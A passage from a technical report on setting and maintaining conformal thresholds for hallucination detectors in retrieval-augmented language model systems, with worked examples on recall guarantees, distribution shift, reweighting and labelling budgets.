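The stricter threshold is below the company's low threshold, which catches 184 hallucinations, so its FPR in validation would be at least 0.25. More calibration data would reduce this cost by bringing the two thresholds closer together. The high-probability version also needs at least 29 hallucinations, compared with 9 for the average one. (Tong and colleagues print 45 for this case, but their formula gives 29. They appear to have swapped it with the figure for a 5% limit and a 10% risk.)

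Under either guarantee, recall can differ between kinds of answer. An overall recall of 0.90 could combine 0.98 on news items with 0.82 on manuals. The company can calibrate separately for each document type, as Angelopoulos and Bates describe, because it knows the type before it applies the threshold. With 100 hallucinations from each type, average recall would be at least 0.90 for both, but the standard deviation of each type's recall would rise to about 3 percentage points.

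### Changes in the hallucination rate

The recall bound still holds under pure label shift because it uses only hallucinated answers. If hallucinations become rarer but still look the same, new ones remain exchangeable with the 200 old ones, so the company does not have to know π. The FPR bound also holds because it uses only answers that are not hallucinated.

Ordinary conformal prediction, which calibrates on both classes together, does not have this property. Suppose it gives the correct label to 95% of supported answers and 70% of hallucinated ones. It is then right for 90% of all answers when π = 20%, but only 85% when π = 40%. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a three-class problem 1,000 times, changing the class shares from 10%, 60% and 30% to 30%, 20% and 50%, and ordinary conformal sets fell short of their target. Calibrating within each class avoids this problem. Neither approach handles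 a change in how hallucinated answers score, which requires other methods.

#### Why precision has no such guarantee

Precision also depends on π, so bounds on recall and FPR do not determine it. At the company's recall and FPR, precision would fall to 7% if π were 1%.

The nearest equivalent applies to a whole batch of answers. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) studies methods that limit the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged items that are false alarms. Each answer gets a conformal p-value, which is small if few supported calibration answers score as high:

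p = (1 + supported calibration answers scoring at least as high) / (n + 1)

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then sorts the m answers in the batch by p-value and finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × q / m, where q is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It flags the i answers with the smallest p-values.

Suppose the company sets q at 0.40 for its 10,000 deployed answers. At the high threshold, p is (1 + 8)/801, or 0.0112. The detector scores 295 answers at least that high, so the limit is 295 × 0.40 / 10,000, or 0.0118. Because p is below the limit, the procedure flags at least those 295 answers. At the chosen threshold, p is 0.101, which is above the limit of 0.054. The procedure adapts to the lower hallucination rate because it uses the number of high scores in the batch, but it relies on supported answers scoring as they did in validation.

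This guarantee also holds only on average across calibration sets. In the simulations, stricter p-values kept the false discovery rate within its limit for 90% of users, but ordinary conformal p-values did so only when the calibration set was very large.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) uses conformal p-values to combine several detector scores for one answer. The method is calibrated on prompts that did not produce hallucinations. With a large enough calibration set, its false alarm rate stays below α with a chosen probability. The guarantee does not cover recall, so teams using the method still have to measure it.

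### Conformal risk control

A hallucinated answer may contain several unsupported claims, and a detector that catches four out of five has done better than one that catches none. Conformal risk control extends the rank method to graded losses such as the share of unsupported claims missed. If the loss runs from 0 to 1, the company uses the highest threshold at which the average loss on the calibration answers satisfies

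average loss ≤ α − (1 − α) / n

For n = 200 and α = 0.10, the limit is 0.0955. If each answer counts only as caught or missed, this limit allows 19 misses among the 200 calibration answers, the same number as the rank rule.

The loss must be monotone, meaning that lowering the threshold can never increase it. The share of unsupported claims that the detector misses meets this condition, but the share of flagged claims that are false alarms does not. Suppose an answer has an unsupported claim scoring 0.9, a supported one scoring 0.6 and an unsupported one scoring 0.5. As the threshold falls past each claim in turn, the false alarm share goes from 0 to 1/2 and then to 1/3.

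*Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that if the loss is not monotone, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps. Monotonicity keeps the chosen threshold stable when one calibration example is removed, and this stability controls the expected loss. Other stable ways of choosing a threshold can therefore have guarantees, even for losses that are not monotone.

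### Removing claims until the rest are correct

A system can delete an answer's doubtful claims instead of flagging the whole answer. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this approach to guarantee, with a chosen probability, that every remaining claim is correct. GPT-4 splits an answer into claims, a scoring method rates each one, the system removes those rated too doubtful, and GPT-4 merges the rest into a new answer.

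The threshold comes from the same rank argument. Scores are reversed, so a higher score means a more doubtful claim. Each calibration answer contributes the lowest score among its incorrect claims. If those claims score 0.5 and 0.8, the answer contributes 0.5, because the system must remove every claim scoring 0.5 or more to remove both. Answers with no incorrect claims rank above all the others. The threshold is again the k-th lowest of these values, and a new answer keeps an incorrect claim with probability at most k / (n + 1).

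Mohri and Hashimoto annotated 50 GPT-4 answers for each of three tasks. On biographies, their filter removed about half of the claims and raised the share of answers with no incorrect claims from under a third to about 80%. On search questions, it removed a quarter of the claims and raised the share by about 15 points. In the biography of a Canadian journalist, it removed his date of birth and supposed award nominations but kept the description of his career.

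They tested the guarantee by splitting each set of 50 answers in half 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. Average correctness closely matched the target, but correctness on individual splits had a standard deviation of about 9 points. Part of that spread comes from measuring correctness on only 25 answers, but a company that calibrated on 25 answers would still have little idea of its actual error rate.

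This guarantee covers all answers, including those that were already correct, so it is weaker than a recall guarantee with the same percentage. If the company calibrated on its 1,000 validation answers for a 95% target, k would be 50, and about 5% of filtered answers would still contain an unsupported claim. Since only 20% of answers are hallucinated, that 5% is a quarter of the hallucinated answers. If π rose to 40% and nothing else changed, about 10% of filtered answers would contain an unsupported claim, twice the 5% limit.

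A filter can also meet its target by deleting everything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, note that the usual measure counts an empty answer as factual. If 60 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 30 of the other 40 are fully correct, measured factuality is 90%, but only 75% of the non-empty answers are correct. They therefore report the share of non-empty answers separately from the factuality of those answers. In tests with reference documents, every scoring method they tried kept few of the true claims at high factuality targets. Using a larger language model to score the claims did not reliably help, and a small entailment model did as well or better with less than a hundredth of the computation.

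### A valid bound on a poor detector

Angelopoulos and Bates note that conformal guarantees hold even if the scores are random noise. With random scores, a detector would have to flag about 90% of all answers to catch 90% of hallucinations. Sinha found a case almost as bad with real detectors. He combined embedding similarity, an entailment model and word overlap, and set a separate threshold for each dataset with a recall target of 95%.

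| Dataset | Source of hallucinations | FPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 0% | 0–1% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 100% | 99–100% |
| RAGTruth | Several language models | 88% | 77–94% |

The recall guarantee held on both datasets. With about 600 calibration hallucinations per dataset, measured recall was 95.8% on Natural Questions and 94.5% on HaluEval, within the expected sampling error of the target. But on HaluEval the threshold was so low that the detector flagged every supported answer, so the guarantee had no practical use there.

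The entailment model ranked HaluEval's answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81. But even if its scores had been normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, a recall of 95% would have required an FPR of about 66%. The actual FPR was higher because the model gave many hallucinations very low entailment scores but scored others as almost perfectly supported. With scores reversed so that higher values indicate hallucination, catching 95% of hallucinations required a threshold of about 0.001, and virtually every supported answer scored above that and was flagged too. Training a classifier to combine the three scores raised AUROC to 0.83 but left the FPR at 100%.

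The GPT-4o mini judge had a false positive rate of 7% on HaluEval, but its recall was only 67%, and it had no threshold that could be lowered to increase recall. Sinha nevertheless concludes from the 7% that the task is solvable by reasoning, and one of the paper's tables lists the figure in a column for 95% recall.

Newer judges come closer to the original target. On RAGTruth, Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol caught 94% of hallucinated answers with a false positive rate of 29%, so the 88% in Sinha's test is mostly due to his detectors rather than the difficulty of the dataset.

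The exact figures deserve some caution. The RAGTruth result comes from 65 supported test answers. The judge's result comes from about 100 answers of each class, so its FPR could be anywhere from 3% to 14%, and an appendix gives it as 11% instead of 7%. Some baselines are imitations of published detectors, so their results may not apply to the originals. Sinha also claims that scores reverse on WikiBio, a set of biographies written by GPT-3, with hallucinations scoring lower than supported answers, but the mean scores he reports there show no reversal. He says his recall guarantee holds with high probability, but his rank rule guarantees recall only on average. These problems do not explain the FPR of 100% on HaluEval.

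Before choosing a recall target, the company should measure the FPR at several candidate targets on its supported validation answers. Its own detector has an FPR of 0.25 at a recall of 0.92, which is high, but the detector is still useful. If the company chooses the target after seeing these results, it should set the final threshold on a fresh sample of hallucinations, because the bound assumes that α was fixed in advance.

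## Conformal thresholds when calibration and deployment data differ

Conformal bounds hold only while new answers resemble the calibration answers. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that their factuality guarantee may be lost if the inputs change drastically. *CARE* (2026), which applies conformal risk control to hallucinations in medical summaries, assumes that calibration and deployment documents are independent draws from the same distribution. If a hospital began summarising a different kind of record, the guarantee would no longer apply, and nothing in the output would show this.

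### How far error rates move from the target

Chen and colleagues measured how much a mismatch between calibration and deployment data harms filters that delete doubtful claims. They tested three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M) on biographies, competition mathematics and search questions, and compared two calibration sets. One consisted of 50 human-annotated examples that GPT-4 had generated for Mohri and Hashimoto's study. The other came from the tested model's own answers to 50 queries.

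With the GPT-4 examples, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on mathematics problems. Some entailment scorers seemed robust to the change when Qwen3-4B wrote the answers, but they kept far fewer true claims. The pattern did not hold for the other two models.

The size of the drop is uncertain for two reasons. With 50 calibration answers and a 90% target, true factuality has a standard deviation of about 4 points even without a shift. People labelled the GPT-4 examples, but GPT-5 nano labelled the test claims, so part of the drop may come from a different labelling standard.

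In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones. GPT-5 nano wrote the replacements and kept only those it judged it might have produced itself. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose.

Much of that drop would have happened even if the new errors had been easy to detect. Replacing one claim in ten puts an error into almost every long answer, and a factuality guarantee weakens as hallucinated answers become more common. If every answer contained an error and the detector scored errors as before, the company's 95% factuality would fall to about 75%. The higher rate would not hurt a recall threshold, but the threshold would still miss a larger share of errors if the new ones were harder to detect.

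Adding enough false claims to the calibration data restored the factuality target, but the filter then left many more answers empty. When 25% of true claims in the test answers were replaced, calibrating on data with 25% or 50% replaced was enough, but calibrating with 10% replaced still left factuality far too low. A team using this approach also has to guess the future error rate before it sets the threshold.

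Thresholds can also fail badly when transferred between datasets. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) used one dataset to set thresholds for withholding unreliable outputs, then applied them to another. The error rate among the outputs that passed exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers.

The direction of transfer between two datasets can matter as much as how different they are. *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* (2026) describes a method for keeping the opening steps of a model's reasoning while limiting the risk that they contain an error. With a target risk of 5%, the method had a risk of 14.8% when calibrated on arithmetic and tested on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The reverse transfer gave 5.1%, so testing only that direction would not have revealed the higher risk in the other.

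### Retriever settings and exchangeability

A retriever can break exchangeability even if the questions and documents stay the same. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026), a study from Fraunhofer and Volkswagen, applied a conformal threshold to retrieved passages instead of answers. The threshold was intended to accept 90% of the passages from the right source. The retriever, a keyword search method called BM25, returned ten passages per question.

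If the assumption held, about 90% of questions should have had at least one accepted passage. The table shows that share for six datasets, along with the share of answers, with and without the filter, that a GPT-3.5 judge rated consistent.

| Dataset | Questions with an accepted passage | Consistent answers, unfiltered | Consistent answers, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAT-QA (finance) | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |
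| FinQA (finance) | 75.8% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| eManual (product manuals) | 82.7% | 78.4% | 69.2% |
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 97.9% | 74.5% | 78.8% |

The calibration data include only the correct passages that reached the top ten. On the financial datasets, BM25 often failed to retrieve the correct passage, so many new searches differed from the successful ones used to set the threshold. On TAT-QA, the filter accepted either all ten passages or none, and the share of consistent answers fell by nearly 16 percentage points.

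A better ranking can also distort the sample. When Geissler and colleagues reranked the passages for Natural Questions with a second model, the acceptance rate rose well above the expected level because correct passages replaced incorrect ones in the top ten. Whether the scores are exchangeable therefore depends on the retriever, the number of passages and any reranking.

The acceptance rate is a warning sign that is easy to monitor because it requires no labels on live traffic. It counts questions with any accepted passage, correct or not, so a rate near 90% is weaker evidence that the threshold still works than a rate of 61% is that it doesn't. Switching from five passages to ten or adding a reranker is reason enough for the company to check the threshold again.

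### Weighting the calibration answers

Weighted conformal prediction is the standard repair for covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration example a weight equal to its likelihood ratio:

w(x) = how common input x is in deployment / how common it is in calibration

For a recall threshold, the calibration examples are hallucinated answers, and the method limits the share of weight below the threshold t:

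weighted miss bound = (weight of new answer + weights of calibration answers scoring below t) / (weight of new answer + all calibration weights)

The threshold is the highest calibration score at which this bound is at most α. The new answer's weight counts towards the misses because its rank is unknown. If all weights are equal, the bound becomes k / (n + 1), as in the ordinary rank rule.

Suppose news items and manuals each supply half of the company's validation answers, but manuals supply 80% of live traffic. Answers based on news items get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and answers based on manuals get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. For simplicity, the example uses ten hallucinated answers and a recall target of 70%, so α = 0.30. The five based on manuals score 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. The five based on news items score 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.85 and 0.90.

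The calibration weights add up to 10. If the new answer is based on a manual, the total is 11.6, and the lowest four candidate thresholds give these bounds:

| Threshold | Miss bound, unweighted | Miss bound, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1/11 = 9% | 1.6/11.6 = 14% |
| 0.35 | 2/11 = 18% | 3.2/11.6 = 28% |
| 0.40 | 3/11 = 27% | 4.8/11.6 = 41% |
| 0.50 | 4/11 = 36% | 5.2/11.6 = 45% |

The ordinary rule gives a threshold of 0.40, and the weighted rule gives 0.35. A new answer based on a news item also gets 0.35, although the two types of answer can get different thresholds in other examples.

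The weights need to be correct only up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels out. The threshold therefore stays the same if the hallucination rate falls from 20% to 5%, as long as hallucinations become rarer by the same factor for both types of document.

If, as in the earlier example, the chosen threshold catches 90 of the company's 100 validation hallucinations based on news items and 70 of the 100 based on manuals, it now misses 130 of the 500 hallucinations in deployment instead of 100. To restore recall to 0.80, the company needs a threshold between its chosen and low ones, where the FPR on validation data is between 0.10 and 0.25.

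Weighting also makes the threshold less stable, because a few answers count for more than the rest. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

For the company, this is 200² / 272, or about 147 hallucinations instead of 200. The standard deviation of recall at a target of 0.80 rises from about 2.8 to 3.3 percentage points.

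Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements from aircraft wings, which they resampled to create a known covariate shift. Over 5,000 trials with a 90% target, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time. With the correct weights, the figure was 90.8%. The results varied more between trials than they did without shift because the effective sample size was smaller.

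### Estimating the weights

The company knows how often each document type occurs, but most shifts are harder to measure. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input probability p of coming from deployment, the input's weight is p / (1 − p), so p = 0.8 gives a weight of 4. On the wing data, weights from each of two kinds of classifier restored average coverage to 91.0%.

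Those data had five features, but a text embedding has hundreds. *KMM-CP* (2026) shows that a classifier can have a small average error and still give badly wrong weights where calibration data are sparse. If the true probability is 0.99 and the classifier returns 0.999, the answer gets a weight of 999 instead of 99 and could outweigh the rest of the company's calibration set.

Capping the weights limits the harm from very large ones. Tibshirani and colleagues kept one classifier's probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, because about 2% of its weights would otherwise have been infinite. *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) studies this approach for shifts in which the true ratio has no upper limit. But a cap gives too little weight to the inputs most typical of deployment.

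Basing the weights on fewer features is often safer. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if the whole shift comes from one simple variable, weights based on that variable are enough. For the company, that variable could be document type. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) created a shift in a single number derived from each medical answer's claims, then used weights to correct the filter for those answers. In live traffic, a team has to work out which variable has changed.

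A team can test its weights before relying on them. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Covariate Balance for Prespecified Corrections* (2026) proposes checking whether the weighted calibration inputs match the deployment inputs on features that matter for the threshold. If deployment documents average 3,000 words and calibration documents average 1,200 after weighting, the weights are inadequate. Passing the check supports the weights, but it does not show that a given input is as likely to produce a hallucination as before.

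If the mix of inputs keeps changing, a fixed set of weights soon goes out of date. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) re-estimates the likelihood ratios as new inputs arrive and uses them to reweight the calibration set. This requires no new labels, but it still assumes covariate shift.

### Weighting by domain

Sometimes the calibration data fall into known domains, such as news, manuals and contracts, but new inputs arrive without a domain label. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, train a classifier to recognise the domain and use its probabilities as weights. For a recall threshold, the method works as follows:

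1. Score the hallucinated calibration answers in each domain.
2. Estimate the probability that the new input belongs to each domain.
3. For each candidate threshold, multiply each domain's probability by (hallucinations flagged in that domain) / (hallucinations in that domain + 1), and add the results.
4. Use the highest threshold at which the total is at least the recall target.

A second version averages the probabilities over a batch of inputs and sets one threshold for all of them. It needs only the average to be accurate, whereas the first version needs probabilities that are calibrated within every possible mixture of domains. Both assume that each deployment input comes from one of the calibration domains.

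With shares of 20% for news and 80% for manuals, the company's chosen threshold gives 0.2 × 90/101 + 0.8 × 70/101 = 0.73, so it fails a target of 0.80. However, these must be shares of hallucinated answers, and a batch average gives shares of all traffic. If traffic were split equally but 2% of news answers and 8% of manual answers were hallucinated, the batch average would be 50% for each domain, although manuals would account for 80% of the hallucinations. To correct for this, the company would have to multiply each domain's traffic share by its hallucination rate, then rescale the results to sum to 1.

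Wang and colleagues tested both versions on photographs in 26 domains, using 100 random mixtures and a 95% target. Both kept coverage at the target in every mixture, while ordinary conformal prediction fell short in some.

#### Similarity weights for unknown domains

If even the calibration data have no domain labels, Wang and colleagues calculate a separate threshold for each new input. They embed the inputs, keep the calibration examples most similar to the new one, and give the closest of these the most weight in calculating the threshold. Their experiments support this version, but they prove no guarantee for it.

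The method needs a lot of calibration data. In the image tests, Wang and colleagues kept only the closest 10% of examples, which would leave the company with 20 calibration hallucinations for each new answer. Weights are proportional to exp(similarity / 0.7), and the new answer has a similarity of 1 to itself. If its 20 neighbours all had a similarity of 0.5, the new answer would carry about 9% of the total weight. The detector could then meet a 95% recall target only by flagging everything. For a 90% target, the threshold would be the lowest of the 20 scores.

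Wang and colleagues also applied similarity weights to hallucination detection. They had LLaMA-3-8B answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and word problems from GSM8K, and used GPT-4o to judge whether the answers were correct. For calibration, they used the hallucinated answers from a balanced pool of 1,638 questions. They then tested the method on sets that mixed the two kinds of question in 100 different proportions, and repeated the test with three uncertainty scores.

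Average recall was close to the target with and without weighting, but weighting reduced the spread in recall between mixtures. The mixtures were as likely to favour trivia as mathematics, so an unweighted threshold that was too high for one and too low for the other would still give average recall close to the target. The smaller spread is the useful result because a deployed system receives one mixture at a time.

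Trivia questions and mathematical word problems are an easy case for this method because an embedding model can separate them almost perfectly and the calibration set contained plenty of both. A shift from one product's manuals to another's would be much harder to detect from embeddings. The labels also recorded whether answers were correct, and the model had no documents to consult, so the test is only indirect evidence about groundedness detectors.

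Anyone implementing the method should check which end of the score distribution sets the threshold. As printed, the instructions for a 90% recall target appear to set it at the 90th percentile of the scores given to hallucinations, which would catch only about 10% of them. The reported recalls follow the target, so the experiments presumably used the 10th percentile.

### Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction

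*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the extreme weights that arise with text. Its method, DS-CP, embeds the calibration prompts and a batch of unlabelled deployment prompts, then trains a classifier on the embeddings to estimate likelihood ratios. In the weighted formula, DS-CP replaces the new input's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. The whole batch then shares one threshold, which a single unusual prompt cannot distort.

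On the ten answers above, the largest weight is 1.6, and DS-CP also gives a threshold of 0.35. With the company's 200 hallucinations, this substitute weight is 1.6/201.6, or 0.8%, of the total. The method becomes more cautious as the calibration data become less relevant. If the weights still added up to 200 but one answer had a weight of 25, the substitute weight would be 25/225, or 11%, of the total. That exceeds the 10% of hallucinations a 90% recall target allows the detector to miss, so no threshold would be valid and the detector would have to flag every answer.

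Lin and colleagues prove a limit on how far coverage can fall below the target. The limit depends on how much scores differ between calibration and deployment examples, and it is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar score distributions. The company cannot measure this limit without deployment labels, so it can use the theorem to understand when the method should work but not to predict recall.

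The test used 16 open models and multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, with calibration on one subject and testing on another, for 272 pairs. Ordinary conformal prediction was set to include the right answer 90% of the time. For every model, coverage fell well below that target on some pairs, and for several models it fell short on more than half of them. DS-CP raised median coverage for every model and made large shortfalls less common. It made the largest corrections where coverage had been lowest and changed little where coverage was already adequate.

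The tradeoff was larger sets of possible answers, though Lin and colleagues describe the increase as modest. In hallucination detection, the equivalent tradeoff is a lower threshold and more false alarms. Lin and colleagues have not tested open-ended answers, which would need different scores and evaluation methods.

### A threshold for the worst domain

A team that cannot estimate the deployment mix can guard against the worst case by calculating a conformal threshold for each domain and applying the lowest to all answers. Recall then meets the target on average in each domain, and therefore in any mixture of them. This method requires no classifier or likelihood ratio.

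On the ten answers, the separate thresholds for a 70% target are 0.40 for news items and 0.20 for manuals, so the worst-domain threshold is 0.20, which flags all ten. The drawback is that most traffic comes from domains that did not need so low a threshold. In Wang and colleagues' image tests, the worst-domain method met its target in all 100 mixtures but exceeded it by a wide margin.

This drawback grows with the number of domains. If the company divided its 200 hallucinations among 20 domains, each threshold would depend on about ten scores, and the lowest of the 20 could be lowest by chance. A few broad domains would work better. When the company knows each document's type, it can use the separate thresholds directly, which maintains recall in any mixture without applying a needlessly low threshold to the easier types.

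*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) offers a compromise in which the team specifies a class of possible covariate shifts in advance, for example with features for document type and length. The guarantee covers any shift in that class, so the team does not need to know which one will occur, but it does not cover a shift involving a feature the team left out.

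### Shifts that weighting cannot repair

Reweighting the calibration set can't account for deployment inputs unlike any in it. Suppose the company adds contracts to its document collection, and 10% of hallucinations then involve contracts. If the detector catches 80% of the others, overall recall could be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.82, depending on how many contract hallucinations it catches. The validation set contains no contracts, so it provides no evidence of where in that range recall will fall.

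Even when the inputs overlap, the validation data may be too weak to support a guarantee. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, study systems that must answer a minimum share of questions automatically and keep the error rate among those answers below a limit. They prove that if a team knows only an upper bound on the weights, no procedure can reliably certify both requirements across all shifts within that bound, however much data it has. Of 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified 583 with the true weights and 8 with estimated weights. It never certified a setting that violated the requirements. On a real shift from questions about Wikipedia to questions about news articles, it certified no threshold.

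Weighting also fails if the same kind of input now produces hallucinations with different scores, which can happen with a new generator. The users, questions and passages stay the same, so a classifier trained on them cannot separate validation data from deployment data and gives every validation answer a weight of about 1. In the earlier case of a generator with subtler errors, recall at the company's chosen threshold fell to 0.40, and weighting by questions and passages would not raise it.

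Including the answer in the input makes covariate shift a reasonable assumption in theory, because whether a given set of passages supports a given answer does not depend on which model generated it. But the weights are then hard to estimate. An embedding barely changes when an answer contains a wrong date, so the classifier is unlikely to detect that such errors have become more common.

Reaching 95% recall required a threshold of 0.474 on Sinha's swapped answers and 0.060 on HaluEval's subtle errors. Reweighting the swapped answers by topic would not correct for this difference in error type.

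A detector that reads the generator's internal activations depends on the generator even more directly. It stops working when the generator is replaced, as *Grounding Probes* points out.

A target for the answers that users see faces one more limit. Kotte shows that if a share μ of all answers is wrong and at most a share α of the answers that pass may be wrong, any method must withhold at least

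(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the answers. This applies to any loss between 0 and 1, whatever the score or calibration method. If the company allows hallucinations in at most 2% of the answers it passes, it must flag at least 3% of answers when π is 5%, and at least 18% when π is 20%. The minimum assumes a detector that ranks every answer perfectly. On the validation data, where π is 20%, the company's low threshold flags 38% of answers, and 2.6% of those that pass are still hallucinated.

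### Why small entailment models did well in one study and badly in another

Chen and colleagues found that small entailment models matched or beat much larger language models at scoring claims, while a similar model failed completely in Sinha's test on HaluEval. The studies measured different things, which makes the results easier to reconcile. Chen and colleagues compared scorers with one another, and all of them kept few true claims at high targets, so matching a large model was not a demanding standard. Sinha measured false alarms at a recall of 95%.

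The errors also differed. The false claims in Chen and colleagues' main tests were mistakes in models' attempts to answer correctly, while HaluEval's were deliberate falsehoods. When Chen and colleagues added plausible false claims of their own, the scorers no longer kept factuality at its target. This is consistent with Sinha's result and suggests that the type of error matters more than the size of the scorer.

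The choice of entailment model probably explains some of the remaining gap. Chen and colleagues' best entailment scorer was trained on whole documents and checked one short claim at a time, while Sinha's basic scorer used a model trained on sentence pairs. When Sinha combined his basic scorer with a newer entailment model to imitate HALT-RAG, the FPR on HaluEval fell from 100% to 57% at a recall of 93%, but the detector would still flag more than half of the supported answers.

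A small entailment model is therefore a reasonable first choice if the company's generator makes mostly obvious mistakes, such as invented events. To check whether it does, the company needs labelled hallucinations from that generator.

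## Resetting the threshold with new labels and monitoring it

Hallucinations are rare in live traffic, so finding them takes many labels. At the company's 5% hallucination rate, labelling 100 random responses yields about five hallucinations. A sample that small isn't enough to choose a new threshold from scratch, but it can be enough to adjust the old calibration curve.

### What a small labelling budget can adjust

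The simplest reset keeps the slope of the Platt curve, a, and changes only its intercept, b, until the predicted hallucination probabilities for the labelled answers add up to the number of hallucinations among them. In a typical sample of 100 deployed answers, the old probabilities add up to about 12.6 but annotators find about five hallucinations, so b must fall. Under label shift, the correct change in b is −1.56, and nothing else needs adjusting.

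The table shows how precisely random samples would estimate each constant if the company's shift were pure label shift. A slope of 1 means the old slope is still right. The ranges cover about 95% of samples, but those in the first row are rough because it has so few hallucinations.

| Random labels | Hallucinations expected | Error in the odds, intercept only | Range for the slope | Suitable reset |
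|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Up to 3 times too high or low | 0.4–1.6 | Intercept, as a rough check |
| 400 | 20 | Up to 1.7 times | 0.7–1.3 | Intercept |
| 1,000 | 50 | Up to 1.4 times | 0.8–1.2 | Intercept and slope |
| 2,000 | 100 | Up to 1.3 times | 0.9–1.1 | Both, or separate thresholds for two or three domains |

Changing only the intercept can go wrong when the odds have not changed by the same factor at every score. In the earlier case where the FPR rose to 0.18, this reset would give the correct overall rate of 5%, but it would put the chance of hallucination above the high threshold at 47% when the true figure is 28%. The internal tool sends answers to reviewers when that chance is above one in three, so it would keep sending these answers even though they are not worth reviewing. Refitting both constants on a large sample would give 33%, which is still too high because no Platt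 curve fits this shift well. Labelling 100 answers with scores above the high threshold would reveal the problem, since annotators would find about 28 hallucinations instead of 47.

Separate thresholds for each domain divide the labels further. If the company spread 400 labels evenly over four domains, it would expect five hallucinations in each. Partial pooling is a compromise that pulls each domain's estimate towards the common one, and pulls harder when the domain has few labels:

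weight on the domain's own estimate = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the domains typically differ, and s is the standard error of the domain's own estimate. Suppose the common change in the intercept is −1.56, the estimate from one domain's labels is −0.60, and τ is 0.5. With 100 labels from that domain, s is about 0.56 and the weight on the domain's own estimate is 0.45, so the pooled change is −1.13. With 1,000 labels, the weight is 0.89 and the pooled change is −0.71. For the internal tool, the threshold on the old probability would be 0.70 with the common change, 0.48 with the domain's own estimate, and 0.61 with the pooled change based on 100 labels. τ is hard to estimate from only two or three domains, so a team with so few may have to take it from past audits.

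### How many labels a recall target needs

With fewer than 19 labeled hallucinations, a conformal threshold for 95% recall flags every answer. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, finding 19 takes 380 random labels on average, and about 530 labels are needed for a 95% chance of finding that many. With 19, the threshold is the lowest of their scores, and true recall still has a one-in-twenty chance of being below 85%. Guaranteeing 95% recall with high probability requires 59 hallucinations, or about 1,180 random labels. With 100 hallucinations, which take about 2,000 random labels to find, the ordinary conformal threshold is the fifth-lowest score, and the standard deviation of recall is about 2 percentage points.

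Sampling by score finds hallucinations faster. As in an audit, the company weights each hallucination by the number of deployed answers it represents. Suppose it labels 600 of its 10,000 deployed answers as follows.

| Score range | Deployed answers | Labelled | Hallucinations expected | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above high threshold | 295 | 100 | 68 | 2.95 |
| High to chosen threshold | 1,055 | 100 | 19 | 10.55 |
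| Chosen to low threshold | 1,485 | 100 | 4 | 14.85 |
| Below low threshold | 7,165 | 300 | 2 | 23.9 |

The 600 labels yield about 93 hallucinations. Finding that many by random sampling would take about 1,860 labels. But this sample contains too many high-scoring hallucinations, so it breaks exchangeability. The ordinary rule for 95% recall would set the threshold at the fourth-lowest hallucination score, which lies between the chosen and low thresholds. True recall at that threshold is only about 87%.

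The weighted rule for covariate shift corrects this. If the company gives each new answer the largest weight, as DS-CP does, the miss bound is 4.5% at the lowest-scoring hallucination and 9% at the next, so the threshold has to be the lowest score. If the company had labelled only 200 answers in the bottom range, each hallucination there would have a weight of about 36, the bound would exceed 5% at every score, and the detector would have to flag everything. By effective sample size, the 93 weighted hallucinations are equivalent to about 55 from a random sample, which would take about 1,100 labels. The company's actual design therefore saves nearly half of the labelling.

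### Adding a judge's labels to human ones

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a small set of human labels with a judge's labels on a much larger set. It uses the human labels to measure the judge's average error and subtracts that error:

estimate = judge's flag rate on all answers − average of (judge's label − human label)

Suppose the company's detector acts as the judge and flags 13.5% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 400, it flags 58 (14.5%), and annotators mark 24 (6.0%) as hallucinated. PPI subtracts this 8.5-point difference from 13.5% and estimates the hallucination rate at 5.0%, compared with 6.0% from the human labels alone.

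Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare PPI with the Rogan-Gladen correction and with PPI++, a version that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flag rate on all answers − flag rate on labelled answers)

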